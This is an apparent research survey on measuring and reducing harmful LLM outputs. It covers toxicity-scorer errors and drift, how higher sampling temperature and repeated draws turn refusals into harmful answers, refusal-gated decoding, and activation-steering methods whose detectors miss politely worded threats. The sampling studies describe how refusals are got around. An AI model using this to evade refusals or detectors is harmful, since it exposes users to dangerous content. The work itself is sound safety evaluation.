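Taking the highest of 25 scores also selects for the scorer's largest overestimates. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 2,000. If a model writes toxic text 5% of the time, only about 1% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. If detoxification reduces the true rate to 0.02%, about 73% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have an any-toxic rate of 1.2% with 25 completions per prompt, if the false alarms were randomly distributed across prompts.

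Welbl and colleagues combined their strictest filter on the training data with the filter on outputs, which cut the any-toxic rate on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1% and expected maximum toxicity from 0.47 to 0.20. They doubted that improvements at rates this low still meant much, so they asked people to rate the outputs.

Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations for each model, deliberately oversampling high-scoring ones. At least three people rated each continuation as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers discarded the "not sure" ratings, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and weighted the averages to correct for the oversampling. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) for the original model.

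Across the methods, average human ratings largely fell as average Perspective scores fell. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the gap between scores and human ratings grew with the strength of the intervention, and after the strongest interventions most of these continuations were false positives. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

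In this experiment, Perspective was more reliable for the mean than for the upper tail. A researcher who lowered the any-toxic rate from 1% to 0.5% might mainly be teaching the model to avoid the word "gay". Perspective's accuracy on model outputs was limited even before detoxification. When three members of Gehman's team rated samples of 100 texts, their ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.83 for web documents but only 0.65 for text from GPT-2.

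### Score drift and the end of Perspective

Perspective also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained it and did not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect on HELM, which used five completions for each of 1,000 prompts. They rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months into the benchmark's run. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, with first place being the least toxic. Its toxic fraction fell by 16% and its expected maximum toxicity by 11% on the same text.

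A small drift in the scorer can change the number of texts above a threshold proportionally more than it changes the mean, because that number depends on the scores just above the threshold. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as those of the full sentences in RealToxicityPrompts roughly were by design, and a new version of the scorer lowers each by 0.05. The mean falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, a drop of 10%. The share above 0.75 falls from 25% to 20%, a drop of 20%. The share above 0.9 falls by half, from 10% to 5%, because just as many texts drop below that threshold but fewer were above it to begin with.

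Model outputs mostly score near zero, so a proportional drift is more realistic for them. For a drift that lowers every score by a small percentage, the exceedance rate at threshold t falls by about that percentage multiplied by

t × f(t) / P(S > t)

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. In constructed case 2, before steering, this factor is about 4 at a threshold of 0.5. If every score there fell by 10%, the mean would also fall by 10%, but the rate above 0.5 would drop from 0.38% to 0.24%, or by 36%. A drift limited to low scores would have the opposite effect, lowering the mean without changing the count.

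Drift is especially hard to notice when a study mixes old and new scores. Many researchers scored new completions but kept the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when the prompts are rescored too, especially on toxic prompts. The 2020 toxic group includes many prompts that no longer counted as toxic in 2023, and these presumably lead to milder completions.

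There seems to be no direct count of how many researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts in 2026. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, but this is only indirect evidence because those papers may not all have used these prompts. Surana and colleagues did use them in 2026, and researchers have also used them to test activation steering. Researchers can still use the prompts with other scorers after Perspective closes at the end of the year, but they won't be able to rescore old completions with Perspective or compare new ones on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will at least be able to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, both on average and among the highest scores.

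## Sampling temperature and other decoding choices

Decoding settings control much of the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, and developers can adjust them without changing the model. Temperature affects rare outputs most because it changes small probabilities by much larger factors than it changes large ones.

### How temperature and truncation change the odds

A token's probability p is proportional to exp(z / T), where z is the model's raw number for it. Dividing the probability of token i by that of token j gives

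p_i / p_j at temperature T = (p_i / p_j at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. As T approaches zero, the odds in favour of the most probable token grow without limit, which gives greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Like top-p sampling, it scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps by a common factor, so the odds between them stay the same.

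Given a harmful request, a model might choose a first token that begins a refusal with probability 0.999 and one that begins a compliant answer with probability 0.001. In this simplified example, the first token determines whether the whole response is a refusal or a compliant answer. Refusals have a toxicity score of 0.01, and compliant answers have a score of 0.80.

| Temperature | Chance of a compliant answer | Mean score |
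|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0108 |
| 1.5 | 0.99% | 0.0178 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.0342 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the odds of a refusal over a compliant answer shrink from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Compliant answers become ten times as common, but the mean score rises by only 65%, because refusals still account for more than half of it. At a temperature of 0.5, compliant answers drop to about one in a million, while the mean falls by just 7%.

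The increase in risk depends on the starting probability. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 turns a chance of one in a million into one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, but it turns a chance of 10% into 19%, which is less than double. An average over many prompts depends mostly on the riskiest ones, so it can hide a steep rise in risk on the safest ones.

Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes the compliant answer, because the refusal token reaches 0.95 by itself. Raising the temperature brings the compliant token back only if the program applies the temperature before truncating, and only once T exceeds about 2.35, where the refusal's probability falls below 0.95.

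Truncation does not prevent compliant answers on prompts where the compliant token is fairly likely. Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts have a 0.1% chance of a compliant answer and the other ten have a 50% chance. Top-p sampling at 0.95 reduces the overall rate of compliant answers only from 0.60% to 0.50%, but it reduces the number of prompts that can produce one from 1,000 to ten.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

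Angell and colleagues gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around refusals. Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

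| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This comparison changes both the decoding rule and the number of draws. Repeating greedy decoding 10,000 times would in principle leave Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6%, because each request would get the same answer every time. A single sample at a temperature of 1.0 may not be more harmful on average than a greedy answer. If all 313 requests had the same query risk, a risk of 0.013%, far below 1.6%, would be enough to produce the 74.0%. The risks are surely unequal, but the table doesn't show whether sampling raised the average. It does show that many requests have a small risk that a single greedy answer would miss.

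The judge's false alarms also matter much more with 10,000 answers per request than with 25. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies a false-alarm rate below about one in 50,000 for that model, if false alarms are spread evenly over requests. The rate could be higher for a model whose refusals discuss the harmful topic at length.

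Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests. Angell and colleagues write that Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but that this changed after 1,000 samples per request. (They call the model Llama-3.2-8B, apparently by mistake, since the only 8B Llama they tested was version 3.1.) By 10,000 samples, Llama was ten percentage points worse. This could happen if Qwen's risk is concentrated on fewer requests, as with the model in the previous section whose any-toxic rate stopped rising with more completions.

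### Changing temperature with the number of samples fixed

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of temperature from that of repeated sampling. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and selected the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten samples per selected prompt at each of three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each sample was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged incoherent text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

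| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Increase from 1.0 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 1.5 times |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 2.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 1.9 times |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 1.9 times |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 2.1 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 4.9 times |

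The share rose with temperature for every model. Llama-3.1-8B started lowest and rose by the largest factor, while Qwen2.5-7B started highest and rose by the smallest. The formula for the odds would predict this, although the models in between don't follow a clear order. Single samples show the same contrast. With the three prompt collections weighted by size, the share of samples that were no longer coherent refusals rose from 1.3% to 7.8% for Llama and from 5.5% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5.

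Differences in truncation may explain part of this. Qwen2.5 used top-p sampling at 0.8 with top-k at 20, which removes many unlikely openings. Llama used a cut-off that adapts to how widely the probability is spread. When Llama used its default top-p of 0.9, the detector had flagged 70.5% of its outputs as degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0.

A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and answering those is an improvement. For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues also found that between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples at a temperature of 2.0 were harmful, depending on the model. The judges gave only yes/no labels, so there is no separate mean to compare with these rates.

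The refusal example above also exaggerates how much depends on the first token. When Qwen2.5 was sampled at temperature 2.0 on prompts it would refuse under greedy decoding, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy response within the first four tokens. About half of those samples still refused, but with different wording.

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding as a remedy. The program first decodes greedily and checks after each token whether the text still matches the beginning of a known refusal. If the match fails, it discards the text and samples a new response at the high temperature. If the match holds to the end, it returns the greedy refusal. The check is quick because refusals are formulaic. On harmful prompts from one benchmark, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals began with the same four words. For prompts that the models did not refuse, the median response time rose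 by only 2.2% to 4.3%.

At a temperature of 2.0, gating raised the average share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. Once the gate has recognised a refusal, the program returns the same refusal every time the user asks again. However, gating doesn't protect against prompts that the model already answers harmfully under greedy decoding.

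### Reasoning models

Temperature also affects reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew five responses per prompt and counted a prompt as safe only if the judge model Llama Guard found all five safe. For R1-7B, a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, the share of safe prompts fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

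That is a much smaller proportional increase than Llama's in the previous test, probably because R1-7B was already so unsafe. At its default temperature of 0.6, about 65% of its single responses to a sample of 60 StrongREJECT requests were unsafe. Jiang and colleagues found that top-p and top-k had no significant effect on safety. This makes sense for such a model, since truncation removes only unlikely tokens and harmful openings were not among them.

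Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, varied the same three settings on two models that they had trained to decide whether to refuse before starting to reason. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. Temperature again had the largest effect. On the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts, both models' attack success rates rose markedly once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Higher values of top-p and top-k also raised the rates, but less.

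The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini. When Chen and colleagues compared four judge models with a vote among them, about 23% of the answers GPT-4o-mini flagged as successful attacks were false alarms. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact rates, though part of it could be spurious if GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes on the stranger text produced at high temperatures.

### Why an ordinary benchmark may show little effect

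Many safety benchmarks score only one response per prompt, and a change in temperature may barely affect their results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and counted how many each model fulfilled. GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if we treat the requests as a random sample.

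Suppose that each of the 308 requests GPT-4o refused had a 0.1% chance of a compliant answer, and that a higher temperature raised the chance to 1%. The expected number of compliant answers would rise from 0.3 to 3, adding about 0.6 percentage points to the fulfilment rate. The benchmark could not reliably detect this change, even though the risk on 70% of its requests had grown tenfold. Someone who sent each of these requests 100 times would easily notice it, because the share of requests with at least one compliant answer would rise from about 10% to 63%.

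The way a benchmark counts incoherent text can also hide the effect. Xie and colleagues treat a response as a refusal unless it contains substantial content that helps with the request, so nonsense counts as a refusal. This is sensible for measuring how much a model helps. But if a high temperature makes some responses compliant and others incoherent, the fulfilment rate may stay the same or even fall.

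A small change in the fulfilment rate is therefore compatible with the large changes that other researchers found in repeated samples. Xie and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues and caution that testing at a fixed temperature may not fully capture a model's safety, because decoding choices can noticeably affect it.

### When a lower temperature makes outputs more toxic

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely continuation even more likely, and sometimes that continuation is toxic. If a toxic continuation is one of only two options and has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 69% at 0.5 and to 100% under greedy decoding.

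Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, found that decoding choices could raise or lower average toxicity. They had GPT-2 and CTRL write up to 200 tokens for each of 5,000 creative-writing prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, then averaged the Perspective scores. On the writing prompts, lower temperatures gave less toxic text, and raising p in top-p sampling increased toxicity only above 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. Xu and colleagues infer that the toxic tokens were mostly in the least likely 10% of the probability mass for GPT-2 and 20% for CTRL.

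The trends reversed on the toxic prompts, presumably because toxic words were among the most likely continuations. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and finally picks the one with the highest overall probability, made the output considerably more toxic on these prompts, especially when it kept more texts.

The effect of top-k sampling is less clear. Xu and colleagues report that a larger k made GPT-2 more toxic on writing prompts, but in their table average toxicity was 0.216 for k = 10, 0.206 for k = 20 and 0.209 for k = 40. Any substantial increase must have come at larger values of k. On the toxic prompts, average toxicity fell steadily from 0.492 at k = 10 to 0.470 at k = 40.

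These results are all averages, so they can't show whether severe outputs followed the same trends. The mean and the any-toxic rate can move in opposite directions if a test set mixes prompts that rarely produce toxic outputs with prompts that usually do. Suppose each sampled completion has a 0.5% chance of being toxic for 950 of 1,000 prompts and an 80% chance for the other 50. Switching to greedy decoding makes the first group's outputs all safe and the second group's all toxic. The share of toxic outputs rises from 4.5% to 5%, and if toxic outputs score 0.80 and the rest 0.01, the mean rises by about 9%. But with 25 completions per prompt, the any-toxic rate drops from 16% to 5%.

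### Using other models to adjust the probabilities

Tuning the decoding settings did not reduce toxicity enough for Xu and colleagues, so they also used a deliberately toxic model as a guide. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts and trained a copy of it on 130,000 of the resulting texts. During generation, the program samples from the original model's k most probable tokens, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−v), where v is the toxic model's raw score for that token.

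With k = 10, this method lowered average toxicity by 35% on the writing prompts and by 47% on the toxic prompts. PPLM, the older method that shifts a model's activations, lowered it by 13% and 6%. Xu and colleagues compared only averages, and their method could in principle make rare outputs more common, because the original model's probability for a token no longer matters once that token is among the top k. In the refusal example, with k = 2, a toxic model that gave both openings the same raw number would raise the chance of a compliant answer from 0.1% to 50%. A model trained on insults might well give the same number to a refusal and to a politely worded set of dangerous instructions.

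DExperts, which Liu and colleagues developed at about the same time, keeps the original probabilities in the calculation. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw numbers that the non-toxic expert and the toxic anti-expert give a token, the adjusted number is

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This is the formula from constructed case 3, written with logits instead of probabilities. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, however likely the token was, whereas temperature raises the odds to a power. The difference matters for rare outputs. Suppose that α = 1.5, that the expert gives a toxic token half the probability the anti-expert gives it, and that the two models match on the alternatives.

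| Toxic token's original probability | With DExperts | With a temperature of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 0.0001% |
| 30% | 13% | 16% |
| 80% | 59% | 94% |

When the toxic token starts with a probability of 30%, DExperts reduces that probability slightly more than the lower temperature does. When the probability starts at 0.1%, DExperts leaves the token about 350 times as likely as the lower temperature does. When it starts at 80%, only DExperts reduces the probability. A test made up mostly of high-risk prompts would therefore favour DExperts, while a test of how many low-risk prompts produce at least one toxic output in thousands of attempts would favour the lower temperature.

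## Activation steering against toxicity

Activation steering changes the model's activations, whereas DExperts changes the token probabilities at the end of the model's computation. Activation steering needs no second model and adds little computing time. However, its basic form shifts the activations by the difference between two averages, and this calculation does not single out the rare outputs with the highest toxicity scores.

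### Building and adding the vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each list contains 2,304 numbers. To build a steering vector, researchers run toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, record the hidden states at one layer, and average each group separately. The vector is the difference in means:

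v = mean of non-toxic hidden states − mean of toxic hidden states

While the model generates text, the program replaces each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Setting α = 1 shifts each hidden state by the distance between the two averages, and setting α = 3 shifts it by three times that distance.

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) built such vectors from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and applied them halfway through Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model of similar size. The result depended on which hidden states went into the averages. At a strength of 3, Gemma's mean toxicity was 0.025 with a vector built from tokens throughout each comment and 0.008 with one built from only the last token of each comment. The same steering strength can therefore have quite different effects in studies that build their vectors differently.

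### Why matching the averages leaves the extremes open

Suppose a hidden state is a single number. Non-toxic texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nine tenths of the toxic texts have the value 1, and the remaining tenth, a rare kind of threat, have the value 11. The toxic mean is 2, so the steering vector is −2. At a strength of 1, it moves the common toxic texts from 1 to −1 and the threats from 11 to 9. The toxic mean is now 0, equal to the non-toxic mean, but the threats are still nine standard deviations away from it.

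The vector would be the same if every toxic text had the value 2, so it contains no information about how far the extremes lie from the average. Rare kinds of toxicity also have little influence on it, because a kind that makes up 1% of the toxic texts has a weight of 1% in the toxic mean. One of the methods below uses only 32 toxic sentences, and there is a 72% chance that a sample of that size contains no examples of this kind.

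Shifting the hidden states equally on every prompt doesn't change the toxicity scores equally, because the resulting text also depends on the later layers and the decoding rule. The same shift may replace an insult on one prompt and change nothing on another.

### Replacing the shift with a map

Transport methods move different hidden states by different amounts. Their name comes from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, note that the difference-in-means vector already solves this problem when both groups of hidden states follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the spreads differ, the solution for a single number x is

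new x = m₀ + (s₀ / s₁) × (x − m₁)

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the non-toxic group, and m₁ and s₁ are those of the toxic group. Linear-AcT, which Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025, applies a map of this kind, a shift combined with a rescaling, to each number in the hidden state separately.

In the example, the toxic values have a standard deviation of 3, so the map sends the common toxic texts to −0.33 and the threats to 3. This puts the threats much closer to the non-toxic mean than the simple vector does, but still three standard deviations above it. According to Makarov, Linear-AcT also moves an activation only if it falls within the range of the fitting data, so the most extreme activations may stay where they are.

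Abdullaev and colleagues based their method, CHaRS, on the assumption that toxicity takes several forms in the hidden states. CHaRS groups the toxic and non-toxic hidden states into clusters, pairs the clusters by optimal transport, and computes a separate displacement for each toxic cluster. During generation, it shifts each token's hidden state by a weighted combination of these displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters. In principle, this could give threats a separate steering direction.

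Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier and a judge model assessed the continuations separately. The reported percentages appear to be shares of continuations flagged as toxic, not mean or maximum toxicity scores.

| Model | Scorer | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Classifier | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Judge model | 10.77% | 4.60% | 3.63% |
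| Llama-3-8B | Classifier | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Judge model | 14.60% | 7.73% | 4.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Classifier | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge model | 10.27% | 6.10% | 4.97% |

CHaRS had the lower share of flagged continuations in every row, although on Gemma the classifier flagged only one or two fewer per 1,000. CHaRS also reduced the share flagged by the classifier more than the share flagged by the judge (by 82% and 66% on Gemma). Perhaps the judge also flags subtler toxicity, which steering removes less completely.

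Makarov doubts that the clusters add much, for a mathematical reason. CHaRS moves each toxic cluster towards the average of the non-toxic clusters paired with it. The pairing uses every cluster in proportion to its size, so the size-weighted average of the displacements always equals the simple difference in means. A token can move differently from this simple vector only if its cluster weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the released code, they barely differ, because the clusters are all at nearly the same distance from any one token.

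Makarov then ran the CHaRS code and compared the results with those of a method that adds the simple vector at every layer. The two methods' mean toxicity was statistically equivalent, within a 10% margin, on both models and at both strengths tested. They could still differ in how often they produce highly toxic text. But when Makarov steered a single layer at a strength of 2, CHaRS and the simple vector gave identical continuations for about half of the prompts, which leaves less room for such a difference.

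### Inputs on which steering backfires

The effect of a single steering vector varies between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that nearly half of the inputs in some datasets were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering had a positive net effect, with high variance between inputs.

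Both teams measured behaviours other than toxicity. Their results make it plausible that a vector against toxicity also backfires on some prompts, but we can't use them to estimate how many. The share matters because in constructed case 3, backfiring on 10% of the prompts was enough to raise the exceedance rate while the mean fell.

Makarov's comparison of two steering methods gives some evidence that a method can lower mean toxicity while raising toxicity on some prompts. It compared the simple vector with a more selective map that uses 32 clusters of individual tokens. This map can weight one nearby cluster up to 22,000 times as heavily as another, compared with 2.7 times at the CHaRS settings. At a strength of 2, the selective map lowered Gemma's mean toxicity by 16% relative to the simple vector, but it raised the score by more than 0.05 on 4.5% of the prompts and lowered it by more than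 0.05 on 5.9%. On Granite, the corresponding shares were 7.0% and 10.2%.

The improvement in the mean was therefore the net result of many gains and nearly as many losses. These figures compare the selective map with the simple vector, so a prompt on which the map did worse may still have produced less toxic output than it would have without steering.

### An experiment with both a mean and an exceedance rate

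Makarov reports both the mean toxicity score and the share of outputs scoring 0.5 or more, so the two can be compared directly. The test used 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote one greedy continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, and toxic-bert, a classifier from the Detoxify family, scored it. The steered results below use a steering strength of 3.

| Model | Steering | Mean score | Outputs at 0.5 or more |
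|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 0.167 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Simple vector | 0.025 | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Selective map | 0.015 | 0.9% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | None | 0.213 | 20.5% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | Simple vector | 0.050 | 4.3% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | Selective map | 0.020 | 1.0% |

The simple vector lowered mean toxicity by 85% on Gemma and 76% on Granite, and lowered the exceedance rate slightly more, by 89% and 79%. Compared with the simple vector, the selective map lowered Gemma's mean by 39% and its exceedance rate by 48%. On Granite, the reductions were 61% and 77%.

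The two measures fell by different proportions, but on both models they give the same ranking of the three conditions. In this experiment, a researcher who looked only at the mean would have correctly ranked the conditions by their rate above 0.5.

The simple vector seems unlikely to have increased the number of Gemma outputs scoring above 0.9. Only 50 of the 3,000 outputs steered with it scored 0.5 or more, so at most 50 can have scored above 0.9. Without steering, roughly 465 outputs scored 0.5 or more, and probably many more than 50 of those scored above 0.9, because Detoxify tends to score clearly toxic texts just below 1.

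The experiment provides much less evidence about very rare outputs. Like the greedy answers in Angell and colleagues' tests, one greedy continuation per prompt can miss prompts that would lead the steered model to write something severe once in 1,000 samples. The prompts were also all toxic, so the figures don't show whether steering raised a small risk on harmless ones.

The size of the extra gain depended on the classifier. Makarov repeated the comparison between the selective map and the simple vector with two classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and the other on ToxiGen, the collection of hateful statements without slurs. On Granite, the selective map kept its advantage with both. On Gemma at a strength of 3, the mean score fell by only 9% with the offensive-tweet classifier, and the 21% fall with the ToxiGen classifier was not statistically significant.

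Makarov suggests that the advantage may come largely from reducing profanity and slurs. The steering vectors and the toxic-bert classifier were both built from comments collected by Jigsaw, so steering may remove exactly what the classifier detects. If so, fewer outputs would receive very high automatic toxicity scores, but veiled hatred would remain about as common as before.

It is also unclear whether treating tokens differently caused the gain. At a strength of 3, a map that moved every token almost identically, but in a slightly different direction from the simple vector, also left 30% less toxicity on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. Much of the improvement might come from finding a better single direction.

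### Steering only when it seems necessary

If steering harms some inputs, one response is to apply it only where the model seems about to write something toxic. CAST, an early method of this kind, compares the hidden state with a reference direction and switches steering on if the two are similar enough. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose a gradual version called DSAS. For each layer, they train a small classifier that reads a hidden state h and returns a number g(h) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how toxic the text is. With the simple vector, the steered hidden state becomes

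h + g(h) × αv

The factor g scales the shift applied to each token, so a token with g = 0.9 gets nine tenths of the normal shift, while one with g = 0.01 stays almost unchanged. This allows a higher steering strength, because neutral text is shifted very little.

The classifier learns from only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Its training input is the average hidden state of each sentence, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. During generation, the program applies the classifier to each token separately.

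Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on prompts other researchers had designed to provoke toxicity. They compared methods at the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise indicates damage to its language ability.

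| Model | Unsteered | CAST | Simple vector | Simple vector with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 14.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 11.1% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The paper defines these numbers as the average toxicity score "or fraction of toxic classifications", so the table could contain either mean scores or the share of outputs classified as toxic. Either way, the table has no second measure to compare them with.

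The GAPS method (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which numbers in a hidden state to change. It first excludes numbers whose values hardly differ between toxic and non-toxic texts. For each remaining number, it compares two normal curves, one fitted to the toxic texts and one to the non-toxic texts, and applies the shift only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. The authors reason that shifting a number already in the non-toxic range won't reduce toxicity and may damage the text.

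To evaluate GAPS, Fereidouni and colleagues sampled ten continuations for each RealToxicityPrompts prompt and reported the share of all continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic. On Gemma-3-4B, this share fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS alone and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. On Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS alone and 2.32% with both.

The any-toxic rate, meaning the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, could have been computed from the same ten continuations per prompt. It must lie between the share of continuations flagged as toxic and ten times that share. On Gemma it was therefore at least 6.5% before steering and at most 4.8% with DSAS and GAPS, so it must have fallen too. With DSAS alone, it could have been anywhere from 3.5% to 35%, so we can't tell whether DSAS alone reduced the number of prompts that lead to toxic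 text.

The 0.48% toxicity rate may be somewhat too low, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the steering strength with the lowest rate within their limits on capability loss, which favours lucky results. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000 continuations, so 0.48% would be just 24 flagged texts. However, if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless text in 500, about ten of those 24 would be false alarms, and the true rate would be lower than reported.

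### What happens when the detector misses

A gate can only reduce toxicity that it detects. Suppose that 89% of an unsteered model's outputs are harmless and have a toxicity score of 0.02, 10% are crude insults scoring 0.60, and 1% are politely worded threats scoring 0.90. The gate detects every insult but none of the threats, so steering lowers the insults' scores to 0.05 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

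| Measure | Unsteered | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Rate above 0.5 | 11% | 1% |
| Rate above 0.8 | 1% | 1% |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Mean toxicity falls by 63% and the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 falls by 91%, but threats are as common as before. Raising the steering strength barely helps. If the detector assigns a threat a gate value of g = 0.01, a strength of 3 shifts its activation by only 3% of the difference in means. An on/off gate such as the one in CAST would not shift it.

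On Gemma-2-2B, CAST removed only about a quarter of the toxicity, while the simple vector removed about three quarters. CAST left perplexity and test accuracy almost unchanged, so the limits on capability loss would have allowed stronger steering. CAST probably failed to detect many of the prompts that led to toxic text, and so didn't steer the model on them. A poorly chosen threshold could have caused this as easily as a flaw in the method.

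When the gate misses a threat, the threat is no worse than it would have been without steering. Compared with steering every token, however, a miss can be bad for the tail if the vector would have softened the threat, or good if the threat is an anti-steerable input, which steering would have made worse. Conditional steering thus limits the damage from backfiring, but it relies on a detector that may fail on unusual texts.

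A detector that is accurate overall can still give a toxic text a low score. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their classifier is well calibrated on toxicity data it was not trained on. But even among texts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.01, about one in 100 is toxic, and steering applies only 1% of the normal shift to it. Setting the steering strength at each token should help somewhat, because a threat that begins politely may become easier to detect a few words later, while steering can still change the rest of the text.

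GAPS could fail to shift extreme values especially, because it relies on two normal curves. Suppose one number in the hidden state has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in toxic texts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in non-toxic texts. At a value of 1, the toxic curve is higher, so GAPS applies the shift. At a value of 5, the non-toxic curve is more than 60 times as high because it is wider, so GAPS leaves the number alone. This requires non-toxic values to be more spread out than toxic ones, which seems plausible for at least some numbers, since ordinary text covers far more subjects.

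### When broken text counts as success

Strong steering can make a model write nonsense, which is rarely toxic, so both the mean and the exceedance rate fall. Makarov produced this failure by pairing the selective map's clusters less precisely, so that every toxic cluster moved towards nearly the same point. At a strength of 3, one continuation on Gemma consisted of little more than "of the" and full stops. It scored 0.002 for toxicity, while the simple vector's readable continuation of the same prompt scored 0.061.

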